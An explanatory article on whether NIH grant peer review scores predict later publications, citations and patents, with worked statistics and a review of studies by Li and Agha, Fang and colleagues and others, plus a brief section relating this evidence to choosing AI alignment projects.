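# How well grant peer review scores predict later research impact

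## How research proposals are scored and what it means to predict impact

In grant peer review, researchers score other researchers' written proposals so that a funder can choose among them. According to Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated edition of a 2015 study, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council had combined budgets of almost $40 billion in 2014, and most of it went to outside researchers whose applications had been vetted by expert committees. Funders who use peer review assume that experts can tell from a proposal, better than chance, which work will matter later. Researchers test this assumption by comparing past scores with what the projects went on to produce.

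Much of the evidence comes from the R01, a grant for a single investigator's research project from the NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health* (Azoulay, 2015), a teaching case with an invented plot but sourced figures, puts the average R01 at $1.7 million over three to five years. R01s take about half of what the NIH spends on outside research.

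### One proposal's path through the NIH

The NIH sends each R01 grant application to one of roughly 200 panels, called study sections, based on its topic. At least three panel members are assigned to read the proposal closely. Each writes a critique and gives a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

The score rates a project's "overall impact", which NIH (2023) defines as the likelihood that the project will "exert a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. Reviewers are therefore forecasting the project's influence, and it is fair to check their forecasts against what happened later.

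The NIH changed its review criteria for applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Reviewers used to consider significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. They now give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research (significance and innovation) and another for its rigor and feasibility (approach). They do not score the team or its institution, but either mark them "appropriate" or note what is missing. The NIH made that last change to reduce the influence of general scientific reputation. Studies that follow grants for five or ten years must for now use grants scored under the older criteria, which let reviewers reward an investigator's standing more freely.

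Reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit and don't use a formula to set the overall score, according to *Scoring & Summary Statements* from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. A project that is important but not innovative can still get an exceptional score.

In the next step, triage, the panel normally discusses only the half of its applications with the better preliminary scores. The rest go back to their applicants with written critiques but no overall score. According to NIH's *Referral & Review*, all regular study sections began this practice at their February 1995 meetings. Researchers therefore have no final scores to compare with later impact for the weaker half of proposals.

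Our biologist's proposal gets preliminary scores of 2, 2 and 4 and passes triage. The assigned reviewers present it, the panel debates it, and the assigned reviewers may change their minds. Then every member, including those who wrote no critique, votes privately in whole numbers. They can see the assigned reviewers' scores as they vote, so a panel of twenty gives far fewer than twenty independent opinions. If the votes average 2.34, the NIH rounds to 2.3 and multiplies by ten, giving an overall impact score of 23. Reviewers used to score from 1 to 5 in steps of a tenth, and one of them told The Scientist that nobody could tell grants apart that finely.

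Some panels score more leniently than others, so the NIH also computes a percentile score, which is a proposal's rank among those its panel reviewed, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). According to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from the NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), the ranking covers everything the panel reviewed at its last three meetings. If the biologist's proposal ranks 24th among 300, it is at about the 8th percentile. Proposals that go to one-off panels get no percentile score.

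The funding line, which the NIH calls a payline, is the score beyond which a funder normally does not fund proposals. For the 2017 fiscal year, NIAID (2016) set an interim line at the 10th percentile for R01 applicants who were not new investigators. Under that line, the biologist at the 8th percentile gets the grant, and a colleague at the 12th most likely does not. The line differs from the success rate, which is the share of applications funded. One reason, according to the general medical sciences institute's *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets*, is that a panel ranks applications bound for many institutes together, and some institutes receive better ones than average. Across the whole NIH, Azoulay counts 9,241 awards from 51,073 applications for research project grants in 2014, a success rate of 18.1%.

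### What the NIH does with scores in 2026

Azoulay described the 2014 funding rule as mechanical: each institute funded its applications in percentile order until the money ran out, with rare exceptions. But NIH (2025) announced in November that its institutes would stop relying on funding lines, starting with the January 2026 round of advisory council meetings. About half of them had used such lines until then. Institute directors writing for NIH (2026) in February confirmed that the new strategy "does not allow paylines". Staff still weigh scores and critiques, but they also consider the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage, the geographic spread of funding and the budget.

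After a lapse in government funding in late 2025 cancelled many review meetings, the NIH cut the share of applications that most panels discuss from about half to between 30% and 35%. The NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends the cut to the January 2027 council round, for which the agency already had more than 35,000 applications under review. Panels label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", and institutes may fund applications from that group.

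NIH grants have also become harder to win, according to the pseudonymous NIH reviewer who blogs as DrugMonkey (2026). *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* puts the overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%, and blames a policy of multi-year funding for much of the drop. By the blogger's reading of NIH data, nearly every application up to about the 4th percentile won funding, compared with about the 9th before. These are one blogger's figures, and they cover a year that ended before the institutes gave up funding lines, so that decision cannot explain the declines.

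NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), published in August with comments due by 13 October, proposes a further change. Panels would still vote as before and the NIH would still compute the averages, but it would report only a category: "most competitive" for the best quarter of applications, "competitive" for the next quarter and "not discussed" for the rest. Applicants, program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils would not see the overall score or the percentile. One reason the NIH gives is that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". The working group behind the plan had reviewed the literature on how well scores predict scientific outcomes.

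The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that peer review would shrink to an eligibility screen and that administrative priorities would fill the gap. It conceded that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but maintained that they may still reflect a real difference between the top and bottom of a panel's list. The two sides therefore agree about closely ranked proposals but disagree about how wide a range that covers. Evidence on outcomes can help settle that disagreement.

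The studies of outcomes date from when a proposal's score largely decided whether it was funded. If institutes now fund many proposals from the middle third, researchers will eventually see the results of work that earlier rounds would have rejected. But those proposals will have only the assigned reviewers' judgments, not an overall score from a full panel.

### Four questions that people confuse

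"Does peer review work?" can mean at least four things, and a study that answers one of them may be silent on the others.

Predictive validity is how closely scores given before the research match outcomes measured afterward. Testing it requires scored proposals and an outcome for each one, measured years later. The study reprinted by Science in the Classroom found that R01 grants with better scores received more citations on average.

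Peer review scores can predict citations even if reviewers learn nothing from the proposals. Suppose researchers at famous universities generally write papers that are cited more, because of talent, equipment or reputation. A panel that simply ranked applicants by university would then produce scores that match later citations quite well. Value-added is the part of the prediction that remains after accounting for the applicant's record, field and institution. If reviewers learn nothing beyond what is in the CV, a funder could rank CVs instead and save them the time spent reading proposals. Estimates of value-added can be too high because statisticians can adjust only for advantages they can measure, so the effect of unmeasured prestige may be mistaken for reviewers' insight. They can also be too low, because an applicant's good record partly reflects skill at choosing problems. Reviewers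 may rightly notice that skill in the proposal, but the adjustment removes it too.

Reliability is the degree to which different reviewers or panels give the same proposal the same score. It can be measured without outcome data by having two panels score the same proposals and comparing the results. High reliability alone is weak evidence that scores predict impact, because reviewers who share a prejudice will also agree. But reviewers often score the same proposal differently, and low reliability limits how well scores can predict anything. In the standard theory of measurement, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If two panels' scores for the same proposals correlate at 0.25, neither panel's scores can correlate with later citations above 0.5, even if citations are measured perfectly.

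The effect of funding, meaning whether receiving the money raises a researcher's output, is separate from predictive validity. It could be large even if a funder drew the winners by lot, because money keeps a laboratory open and pays its students. A funder that cites its grantees' long publication lists as proof of good selection confuses the two. For this reason, economists who study NIH scores often compare funded grants only with other funded grants. Every project in the comparison received money, so the money itself cannot explain why those with better scores did better. However, the comparison leaves out every rejected proposal.

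The NIH's phrase "imperfect discriminative ability" could mean that another panel would have ranked the proposals differently, which is a problem of reliability, or that the ranking has little to do with later results, which is a problem of predictive validity. These problems need different remedies, because adding reviewers reduces random disagreement but does not correct errors that the reviewers share.

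### The outcomes researchers count

Most studies measure impact by counting outcomes recorded in databases. A study in Science in the Classroom, covering 137,215 R01 grants funded from 1980 to 2008, uses a typical set. It counts the publications that acknowledge a grant within five years of its approval, and the citations those publications had received by 2013. It also counts hit publications, defined as the top 5%, 1% or 0.1% most cited papers of their year, and patents that either acknowledge the grant or cite a paper it supported. Hit publications usually stand in for breakthroughs, which no database records.

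Raw citation counts are misleading when grants differ in age or field. A grant from 1985 has had more time to collect citations than one from 2007, and a hundred citations may be ordinary in one field but exceptional in another. Researchers therefore usually compare grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year. These comparisons still leave open whether citations reflect scientific worth at all.

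The outcomes are also very unequal. Among these R01 grants, the median was 116 citations, but a small number of highly cited grants pulled the mean up to 291. The standard deviation was 574, and some grants passed 10,000 citations. A lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve) with the same median and mean would put about half of all citations in the top tenth of grants.

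That inequality affects what a funder should want from its reviewers. A panel that reliably rejects weak projects but cannot identify the rare great one will raise the typical project's impact but may barely change the total. Even a modest ability to identify great projects could raise the total a lot.

### Correlation, r squared and AUC

Studies of peer review report their results using three main statistics, and the same data can look impressive in one and weak in another. Six invented grants are enough to show how each one works.

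| Grant | Percentile score (0 is best) | Citations | Half by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 400 | high |
| B | 4 | 50 | low |
| C | 6 | 150 | high |
| D | 8 | 200 | high |
| E | 10 | 100 | low |
| F | 12 | 60 | low |

The correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Here the mean score is 7 and the mean citation count is 160. To calculate r, we first multiply each grant's difference from the mean score by its difference from the mean citation count. For grant A, this gives −5 × 240 = −1,200, and the products for all six grants add up to −1,500. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, 70 for scores and 85,000 for citations, which puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. This gives r = −1,500 / √(70 × 85,000), or about −0.61. The sign is negative because low percentile scores are the good ones,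 so a panel that predicts well produces a negative r. Some researchers flip the scale to avoid confusion.

Squaring r gives r squared, the share of the variation in citations that a straight line through the scores accounts for. Here it is 0.38, or 38%.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-outcome grant had a better score than a randomly chosen low-outcome one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table has three high-outcome grants and three low-outcome ones, which makes nine pairs. Grant A has a better score than all three low-outcome grants. C and D each have a better score than E and F but a worse one than B. The high-outcome grant therefore has the better score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78.

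If grant D had received 2,000 citations instead of 200, the AUC would still be 0.78, because D was already in the high half. The correlation, however, would move from −0.61 to +0.02, and r squared would fall to almost zero, because of one extreme value at a middling score. Using the logarithm of citations, which reduces the influence of extreme values, brings r back to about −0.19. When outcomes are as unequal as R01 citations, a study's conclusion can depend on which statistic it uses and whether it takes the logarithm of citations, and in a small sample it can depend on one paper.

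A small r squared is also easy to misread. If the correlation between scores and citations is 0.1 in size, r squared is 0.01, so scores account for 1% of the variation in citations. But in a straight-line fit, a grant whose score is one standard deviation better is predicted to receive 0.1 standard deviations more citations. With the R01 standard deviation of 574, that is 57 more citations, about a fifth of the mean. Such scores would be nearly useless for predicting the citations of one particular grant but still useful to a funder that picks thousands.

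### Why people who choose alignment projects look to this evidence

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes work on training methods, tests for deceptive behavior and ways to inspect what happens inside a model. People who propose such projects often write a theory of impact, an explicit account of how the project should lead to its intended benefit. For example, a researcher might argue that a test detects deception, that developers will use it before release, and that they will hold back a model that fails.

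Grant-makers, research managers and mentors choose among alignment projects partly on the strength of their theories of impact. They have little history to check those choices against, because the field is young and success would often mean that an accident never happened, which nobody can count. Biomedical grant review, by contrast, has decades of expert judgments on written proposals and a record of what the chosen projects produced. The comparison is loose, though. NIH reviewers forecast a project's influence on a research field, and citations measure something close to that. A theory of impact predicts what developers will do and how AI systems will then behave, and an alignment paper can collect hundreds of citations without changing either.

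## Whether better scores go with more impact across funded grants

The main evidence that NIH scores predict impact is a study of 137,215 funded R01 grants by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, reprinted by Science in the Classroom. Grants with better scores produced more publications, citations, hit publications and patents. Most of this link remained when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar records, which they took as evidence that reviewers learn something from reading proposals.

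### Why the sample has no rejected proposals

Studying only funded grants keeps the effect of the money out of the comparison, but it can make the link between scores and citations look weaker than it is. If an institute funds a badly scored proposal only when its staff know something good about it, the badly scored grants in the sample would be better than most badly scored proposals.

They considered this risk small because, by their account, the NIH funded grants out of score order in fewer than 3% of cases. As a check, they looked only at grants with scores of 15 or better, where the NIH funded almost 93% of applications and staff had little room to select. In that range, a score one point worse was associated with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% in the full sample. Less selection could explain the difference, or scores may be more predictive among the best proposals. Range restriction,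 the subject of a later section, may also weaken the link in the full sample.

### The six models

Li and Agha used Poisson regression, a method for modeling counts. Their model assumes that each extra point of percentile score multiplies the expected number of citations by the same factor. They started with the score alone, then added facts about the grant and the applicant in steps. If scores were linked to citations only because they reflected one of those facts, such as a long publication list, the link should disappear once the model included that fact.

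| Information in the model | Coefficient for citations | Fewer citations if the score is one standard deviation worse | Fewer publications if the score is one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score only | −0.0203 | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| 2. Adds panel, year and institute | −0.0215 | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| 3. Adds publication record | −0.0162 | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 4. Adds degrees and career stage | −0.0164 | 15.4% | 7.5% |
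| 5. Adds earlier NIH grants | −0.0162 | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 6. Adds institution, gender and ethnicity | −0.0158 | 14.8% | 7.3% |

One standard deviation of percentile scores in this sample is 10.17 points. The last model's coefficient is −0.0158 per point, and −0.0158 × 10.17 = −0.1607. Since exp(−0.1607) = 0.852, a score one standard deviation higher goes with about 15% fewer citations. So if the same panel in the same year put two applicants with similar records at the 5th and 15th percentiles, the second should expect about 15% fewer citations.

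In model 2, Li and Agha removed differences in age and field between grants by comparing each grant only with others that the same panel had reviewed in the same year. They also allowed for differences between institutes. The citation gap grew slightly, but the publication gap shrank a lot, so much of the raw link between scores and publication counts must have come from differences between fields and periods.

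In Model 3, Li and Agha tested whether panels only rank CVs. They counted each applicant's publications over the previous five years, the citations to them, and how many were among the most cited 5%, 1% and 0.1%, with separate counts for papers on which the applicant was first or last author. They included only citations up to the time of review, since reviewers could not have known about later ones. Controlling for these measures reduced the coefficient by a quarter, so the panels' scores partly followed the applicants' records, but most of the link between scores and impact remained.

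The other steps made little difference. Model 4 adds the applicant's degrees and the years since the last degree, to test whether panels favor senior people. Model 5 adds earlier NIH grants, to test whether panels reward practice at writing proposals. Model 6 adds the institution's rank by number of NIH grants, along with gender and ethnicity (estimated from names), in case prestige or access to resources influenced both the scores and the citations.

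When Li and Agha controlled for award size, the citation coefficient was −0.0158, so larger budgets for better-scored projects do not explain the result. They also counted everything an applicant published in the five years after approval, including papers that did not acknowledge the grant. By this count, each one-point worse score was associated with 1.0% fewer citations instead of 1.6%. They had expected a weaker link because the count includes work that the panel never assessed.

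Scores explain little of the variation in citations among funded grants, although the large sample makes the estimates precise. When Li and Agha fitted a straight line without controls, each extra point went with 5.3 fewer citations. Multiplying that slope by the ratio of the standard deviations, 10.17 / 574, gives a correlation of about −0.09, so scores account for less than 1% of the variation. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the biochemist Jeremy Berg also noted "a lot of scatter at every score", with some well-scored grants producing little and some that barely won funding becoming highly successful. Fang and colleagues later reanalyzed the same data and emphasized how much variation scores leave unexplained.

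### Hit publications, patents and little-cited work

Among funded grants, Agha and Li found something close to the opposite of a common complaint about peer review. Critics say that panels may weed out weak proposals but are bad at recognizing path-breaking ones, as Agha described in Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, an interview about the study.

With all the controls in place, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer publications in the top 0.1% of their year by citations, 19.1% fewer in the top 1% and 16.0% fewer in the top 5%. The link is therefore stronger for the most cited papers than for citations in general. The estimate for the top 0.1% is less certain because such papers are rare, and its standard error gives a range of about 18% to 26%.

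Most of the difference in hits appears among the very best scores. The average grant produced 0.05 papers in the top 0.1%, or one for every twenty grants. Applicants scored near the 0th percentile produced about 0.05 more than similar applicants near the 10th, a difference as large as the average itself. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, a ten-point difference predicted only 0.0004 more, or four papers for every ten thousand grants. Li and Agha concluded that panels reward projects with a chance of very high impact. This counters the claim that panels always prefer safe work, but only for funded proposals, since panels could still have rejected other bold ideas.

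A score one standard deviation worse also went with about 14% fewer patents, both for patents that acknowledge the grant and for patents that cite its papers. Grants averaged 0.10 patents of the first kind and 4.75 of the second. Private firms hold most of the patents that cite a grant's papers, so these patents can reflect uses that the applicant never planned. Li and Agha think their estimates are too low because some grants will lead to patents many years later.

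Scores did not predict which grants would avoid little-cited work. Grants with better scores had slightly more publications in the bottom half by citations, and Li and Agha found no clear relationship for the bottom fifth. Better-scored grants may produce more papers of every kind. A count of little-cited papers also leaves out the worst outcome, a project that publishes nothing. Panels screen out weak work mostly by rejecting proposals, so this result among funded grants does not show that they are bad at it.

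The research blog Nintil nevertheless concluded from it that funders could use publication data to shortlist good scientists and then ask reviewers to choose among them. That might work, but a study of funded grants cannot test it, because the sample includes people with weak records only if a panel liked their proposals or staff made an exception.

### Grants that institutes funded out of order

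Among grants with scores up to the 50th percentile, those with worse scores had fewer citations after accounting for the applicant's record and field. Past the 50th percentile, grants with worse scores had more citations. This second group was about 1% of the sample, or some 1,400 grants. Many of them probably date from before 1995, when panels stopped giving final scores to the weaker half of applications.

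The NIH would not normally have funded these proposals, so someone at an institute must have made an exception. Li and Agha concluded that program officers, the NIH staff who manage grants, had found a small group of proposals that were better than their scores implied. Nintil agrees that someone applied extra judgment and that it worked. This explanation is reasonable because an officer needs a stronger case to fund a proposal at the 70th percentile than one at the 55th. If that case rests on scientific promise, the exceptions with the worst scores should turn out best.

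This doesn't show that program officers choose better than panels, because they picked a few proposals from a very large pool and nobody knows how the ones they passed over would have done. The officers could also read the panel's critiques, so their judgment added to peer review rather than replacing it. The curve is also imprecise at that end. Li and Agha estimated each point from up to a fifth of the sample, so around the 60th percentile most of the grants behind the curve had much better scores.

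Institutes also make exceptions for reasons other than promise. In *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021), the inspector general of HHS, the NIH's parent department, audited 540 grants that six institutes funded in fiscal year 2018 and found that the institutes had funded 109 of them out of order. The diabetes institute funded 67 of its 130 sampled grants this way, and the neurology institute 8 of its 184. Some exceptions served research priorities or responded to new threats to public health. The files for 72 of the 109 grants described the strengths of the research, but the files for the other 37 contained little or no reasoning.

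The auditors looked at a later period and at more types of grants than the R01, so their count does not contradict the estimate of under 3%, but it does show that an institute can fund grants out of score order often and for many purposes. Now that NIH institutes have given up funding lines, staff have much more room to do this. The record of 1,400 unusual grants is too narrow to predict how well they will choose.

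### Do reviewers see merit in the ideas?

In *How Effective is Peer Review?*, slides for an NIH meeting, Li (2015) gave the comment that a project is "just more of the same" as an example of what a reviewer can add to the information in a CV. Li and Agha infer that panels do add such judgments, because their scores predict citations even among applicants with similar records. That inference fails if something missing from the models leads to both better scores and more citations.

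Fame is the best-known alternative explanation for the link between scores and citations. The sociologist Robert Merton described a "Matthew effect", in which well-known scientists get more credit than others for work of the same quality. A famous applicant might therefore get a better score and later more citations without having a better idea. Li and Agha found that the link hardly changed when they accounted for seniority, earlier grants and institution. Scores also predicted citations about as well for applicants within ten years of their last degree (1.6% fewer citations for each point worse) as for more senior ones (1.4%). Newer researchers have had less time to become famous, though they may benefit from a famous mentor's name.

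In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) estimated how many citations fame brings by itself. They took papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, and matched each with a very similar paper by someone who had not won. The appointment could not have improved papers that already existed, so any extra citations afterward had to come from a change in how other scientists saw them. The increase was small and short-lived. Bob Grant put it at 12% in The Scientist, for papers that came out just before the appointment. It was larger when quality was harder to judge, as with papers in new areas or lower-profile journals, and MIT News reported that younger, less prominent researchers were also more likely to benefit.

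In Li and Agha's last model, a score one standard deviation better goes with about 17% more citations (1 / 0.852 = 1.17). For fame to explain all of this just by changing how others see a paper, the better-scored applicants would need an unmeasured advantage over rivals with similar records and institutions, and it would have to raise citations more than a Howard Hughes appointment does. This seems unlikely. But fame also helps scientists attract money and good students and then do better research, an effect Azoulay and colleagues deliberately excluded. The difference between being unknown and being eminent may also affect citations much more than one more honor did for people who were mostly well established already. Azoulay and colleagues' result makes it hard to explain the whole link by reputation, but reputation may still explain some of it.

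**Skill at writing proposals** could explain the link only if it also led to more citations, perhaps because people who write clear proposals also write clear papers. Li and Agha's estimate did not change when they controlled for earlier NIH grants. Each one-point worsening in score went with 1.4% fewer citations for applicants with no earlier NIH grant and 1.5% fewer for those who had one. Past grants are a crude measure of writing skill, however, since people win them for many reasons and nobody rated the writing itself. Clear writing may also come from clear thinking about the problem, in which case reviewers are right to reward it.

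Unmeasured traits of the applicants, such as judgment or a talent for running a laboratory, are the hardest to rule out. Li and Agha admit that their variables cannot capture everything, but argue that the missing traits would probably not change the result much, because adding further facts about the applicants hardly changed it once the publication record was in the model. This argument works only if the missing traits resemble the ones they added. Career stage and institution may have changed the result little because the publication record already covered most of the same information.

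One of Li and Agha's checks suggests that the applicant's record matters more than their main model shows. When they measured the record over ten years as well as five and cut each measure into 25 bands, the coefficient shrank from −0.0158 to −0.0131. The smaller coefficient means about 12% fewer citations for a score one standard deviation worse, and the record then explains about two fifths of the link found in model 2. Their main measure of the record also contains errors, because they matched papers to people by last name and initials and so sometimes credited applicants with other people's work. Among applicants with rare names, the coefficient was −0.0144. Reviewers who know the field see a fuller record than any of these models contain, and nobody knows how much of the remaining link that would explain.

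Reviewers may also be responding to results that already exist. In the sample, 44% of the grants were renewals, for which the panel could look back on years of work under the earlier award. A score ten points worse went with about 17% fewer citations for renewals and 12% fewer for new projects. Agha told Science News that mature research is easier to judge, but that the link is clearly there for new grants too. However, many new proposals also contain extensive preliminary data, often paid for by an earlier grant. A panel that spots a promising experiment already under way gives the funder useful information that the CV does not show, but this is easier than judging an untested idea from a written argument. Li and Agha's data cannot separate these two abilities.

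## Whether scores can rank strong proposals near the funding line

Li and Agha's sample included grants scored past the 50th percentile, a range that the NIH now seldom funds. The hard choices are between much stronger proposals. An institute with money for one more grant might have to choose between proposals at the 8th and 14th percentiles. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed only the better-scored grants in the same data and concluded that scores in this range are poor at separating productive grants from unproductive ones.

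### The reanalysis of the best-scored grants

Fang and colleagues limited their analysis to the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH funding lines seldom go past the 20th percentile and some institutes had recently set theirs near the 10th. They used the same publication and citation counts as Li and Agha.

Better scores still went with more output. In a straight-line fit, grants had 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer publications for each point their score worsened. A ten-point difference would mean 96 citations, which is large compared with the 116 citations of the median grant in Li and Agha's full sample. But the line accounted for less than 1% of the variation among grants (r squared = 0.0078). Fang and colleagues also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can pick up curved relationships, and it accounted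 for about 1%.

The relationship between scores and citations is no weaker among the best-scored grants than in Li and Agha's full sample, where scores explained about as little of the variation in citations. Citations fell more steeply with each point among the best-scored grants than in the full sample, where they fell by 5.3 per point, and this made up for the narrower range of scores.

Fang and colleagues compared the average output at each whole-number score. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than grants with worse scores. From the 3rd percentile on, they found no such difference and concluded that scores cannot accurately predict productivity between the 3rd and 20th percentiles.

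Comparing neighboring percentile scores is a weak test of whether scores can rank strong proposals. Each percentile had about 5,000 grants, and citations per grant had a standard deviation of around 600, so the difference between two neighboring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. The expected difference is only 9.6 citations, so the test would usually miss a real difference between the 7th and 8th percentiles. Finding no difference there is little evidence that grants at the 5th and 15th percentiles are cited equally.

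Another test split the grants into halves at 128 citations. The more-cited half had an average score of 9.2, and the less-cited half 9.9. The AUC was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.54), compared with 0.5 for chance.

They also illustrated the overlap with a hypothetical funding decision. If a funder could support only half of these grants and followed the scores, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% by coin toss. The 58% looks high, since average scores only 0.7 points apart would probably produce a figure nearer 53%. Ties at the cutoff score may explain the difference.

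Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score (percentile 0), 334 (17%) had no citations. We would need the share for grants at the 10th or 20th percentile to judge whether that is high. Some of the 334 projects may also have produced papers that the data would miss because they did not acknowledge the grant.

### The weaknesses that Fang and colleagues admit

The most serious weakness is that the researchers could not adjust citations for the year of the award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and more recent grants tend to have better scores because funding lines tightened. These trends could link better scores to more citations even if panels could not pick good projects. But older grants had more time to collect citations, which would have the opposite effect.

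Fang and colleagues point out that the award year did not affect the relationship between scores and impact in Li and Agha's analysis. That holds for the slope, which hardly changed when Li and Agha added the panel, year and institute to their model, but not for r squared or the AUC. Differences in age and field add scatter unrelated to scores, which lowers both statistics. Panels rank proposals in one field at one time, so the AUC within a panel may be somewhat better than 0.54.

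Grants that institutes fund out of score order can also bias the results. Fang and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office report that counted 13% of R01 applications funded in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 as exceptions to the funding line. Li and Agha had put out-of-order funding at under 3%. Institutes tend to fund such grants late in the fiscal year and often with reduced budgets, which could lower the grants' output and make scores look more predictive than they are. If staff pick exceptions for their promise, the bias would make scores look less predictive.

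### Why both papers can be right

Li and Agha estimated how average citations change with the score, while Fang and colleagues examined how well scores sort individual grants. A worked example shows how average citations can change substantially with the score even when scores sort individual grants poorly.

Li and Agha's estimate suggests that a funded grant scored ten points better than another can expect about 15% more citations. How often will the better-scored grant be the more cited of the two?

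The answer depends on how widely citations vary. If we again assume that they are lognormal, their mean divided by their median equals exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms. For the R01 grants this ratio is 291 / 116 = 2.51, which gives σ = 1.36.

A 15% higher mean shifts the better-scored grant's bell curve of log citations to the right by ln(1.15) = 0.14. If the two grants are independent and have the same σ of 1.36, the difference between their log citations has a standard deviation of 1.36 × √2 = 1.92. The chance that the better-scored grant gets more citations is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of 0.14 / 1.92 = 0.073, or about 53%.

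The result does not depend much on the assumptions:

- If we estimate σ from the mean and the standard deviation of 574, instead of the mean and the median, the answer is still 53%.
- If citations varied less within one panel and year, with σ = 1, it would be 54%.
- With Li and Agha's steeper estimate for grants scored 15 or better (2.9% per point), ten points go with about 34% more citations, and the chance rises to 56%.
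- A lognormal curve leaves out grants with no citations at all. If these are equally common at both scores, they bring the chance slightly closer to 50%.

We can also check the two papers against each other. Li and Agha's score-only model, which like the reanalysis has no controls, has a coefficient of 0.0203 per point, ignoring the sign. Scores in the reanalysis have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so a score one standard deviation better goes with a difference of 0.0203 × 5.6 = 0.114 in log citations. Dividing by 1.36, the standard deviation of log citations, gives a correlation of 0.084. If scores and log citations are both roughly normally distributed, splitting the grants at the median by citations should separate the average scores of the two halves by 1.6 × 0.084 standard deviations, or 0.75 points. Fang and colleagues observed a gap of 0.70 points. The two results are consistent,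 and the papers' headlines differ because one describes averages and the other describes individual grants.

### How much a weak ranking is worth

A small advantage adds up over many choices. Suppose a funder compares two equal-sized groups of grants, one scored ten points better than the other, and the better-scored group is again expected to receive 15% more citations per grant. We can use the R01 mean and standard deviation to estimate how often that group would receive more citations in total.

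| Grants in each group | Chance that the better-scored group gets more citations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

Scores therefore carry some information about later citations, since Fang and colleagues' confidence interval for the AUC excludes 0.5, but too little to put any two good proposals in order with confidence. By the method above, two scores would have to differ by roughly 17 to 31 points before the better-scored grant had a 60% chance of being more cited. The low end uses Li and Agha's steeper estimate for the best-scored grants, and the high end uses their estimate for the full sample. The Society for Neuroscience and the NIH both accept that a panel cannot separate proposals ranked close together, but even proposals with quite different scores can be hard to separate by later citations.

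Ignoring the ranking would still mean fewer citations. Suppose a funder can afford only half of the proposals in the top 20%. The better-scored half would average about the 5th percentile, compared with the 10th for a half picked at random. On Li and Agha's estimates, that five-point difference corresponds to about 8% to 16% more citations per grant, which is roughly what a funder would lose under the lottery among good proposals that Fang and Casadevall (2016) recommend in *Research Funding*. The estimate has the same problems as Li and Agha's study, and a funder may reasonably think that a gain of this size does not justify the work of ranking.

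### Studies of single NIH institutes

Studies of grants from individual institutes, published before and after Li and Agha's paper, mostly found weaker links. In *Percentile Ranking and Citation Impact of a Large Cohort*, Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2014) followed 1,492 new cardiovascular R01 grants that the NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 2001 and 2008. They measured three outcomes: citations per million dollars of funding, citations within two years of publication, and the two-year citations of each grant's most cited paper. None had a steady relationship with the percentile score, even after they accounted for grant length, the number of authors and grants behind each paper, whether the applicant was early-career, and the funding of the applicant's institution.

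An exploratory machine-learning analysis by Danthi and colleagues, however, found signs that the grants with the very best scores produced more of the most highly cited papers. This result fits the other two studies, so it deserves more weight than an exploratory finding from a single sample normally would. Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better stood out, and in Li and Agha's data the curve for hit publications was steepest among the best scores. Panels may be able to identify a few outstanding proposals but have much more trouble ranking the rest.

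In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why these studies seemed to conflict. They examined 6,873 new cardiovascular R01 grants that the heart institute funded between 1980 and 2011 and counted the resulting top-10% articles, those cited more often than 90% of articles of the same type, topic and year. The grants produced 62,468 articles, of which 13,507 (22%) were in the top 10%, so the funded work was cited well above the norm for its field.

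Lauer and colleagues found that better-scored grants had modestly more top-10% articles, but the AUC was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.53), lower than in Fang and colleagues' analysis. They compared each article only with others on its topic and from its year, which avoided the main weakness of the Fang analysis, the missing adjustment for award year. That weakness is therefore unlikely to explain why scores sort grants so poorly, at least in cardiovascular research.

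Lauer and colleagues also found that better-scored grants received larger budgets. When they counted top-10% articles per million dollars, the link with scores disappeared. For example, if a $2 million grant's papers receive 240 citations and a $1.5 million grant's papers receive 200, the larger grant has 20% more citations but fewer per million dollars (120 versus 133). Lauer and colleagues concluded that the apparent conflict mostly reflects different questions and outcomes.

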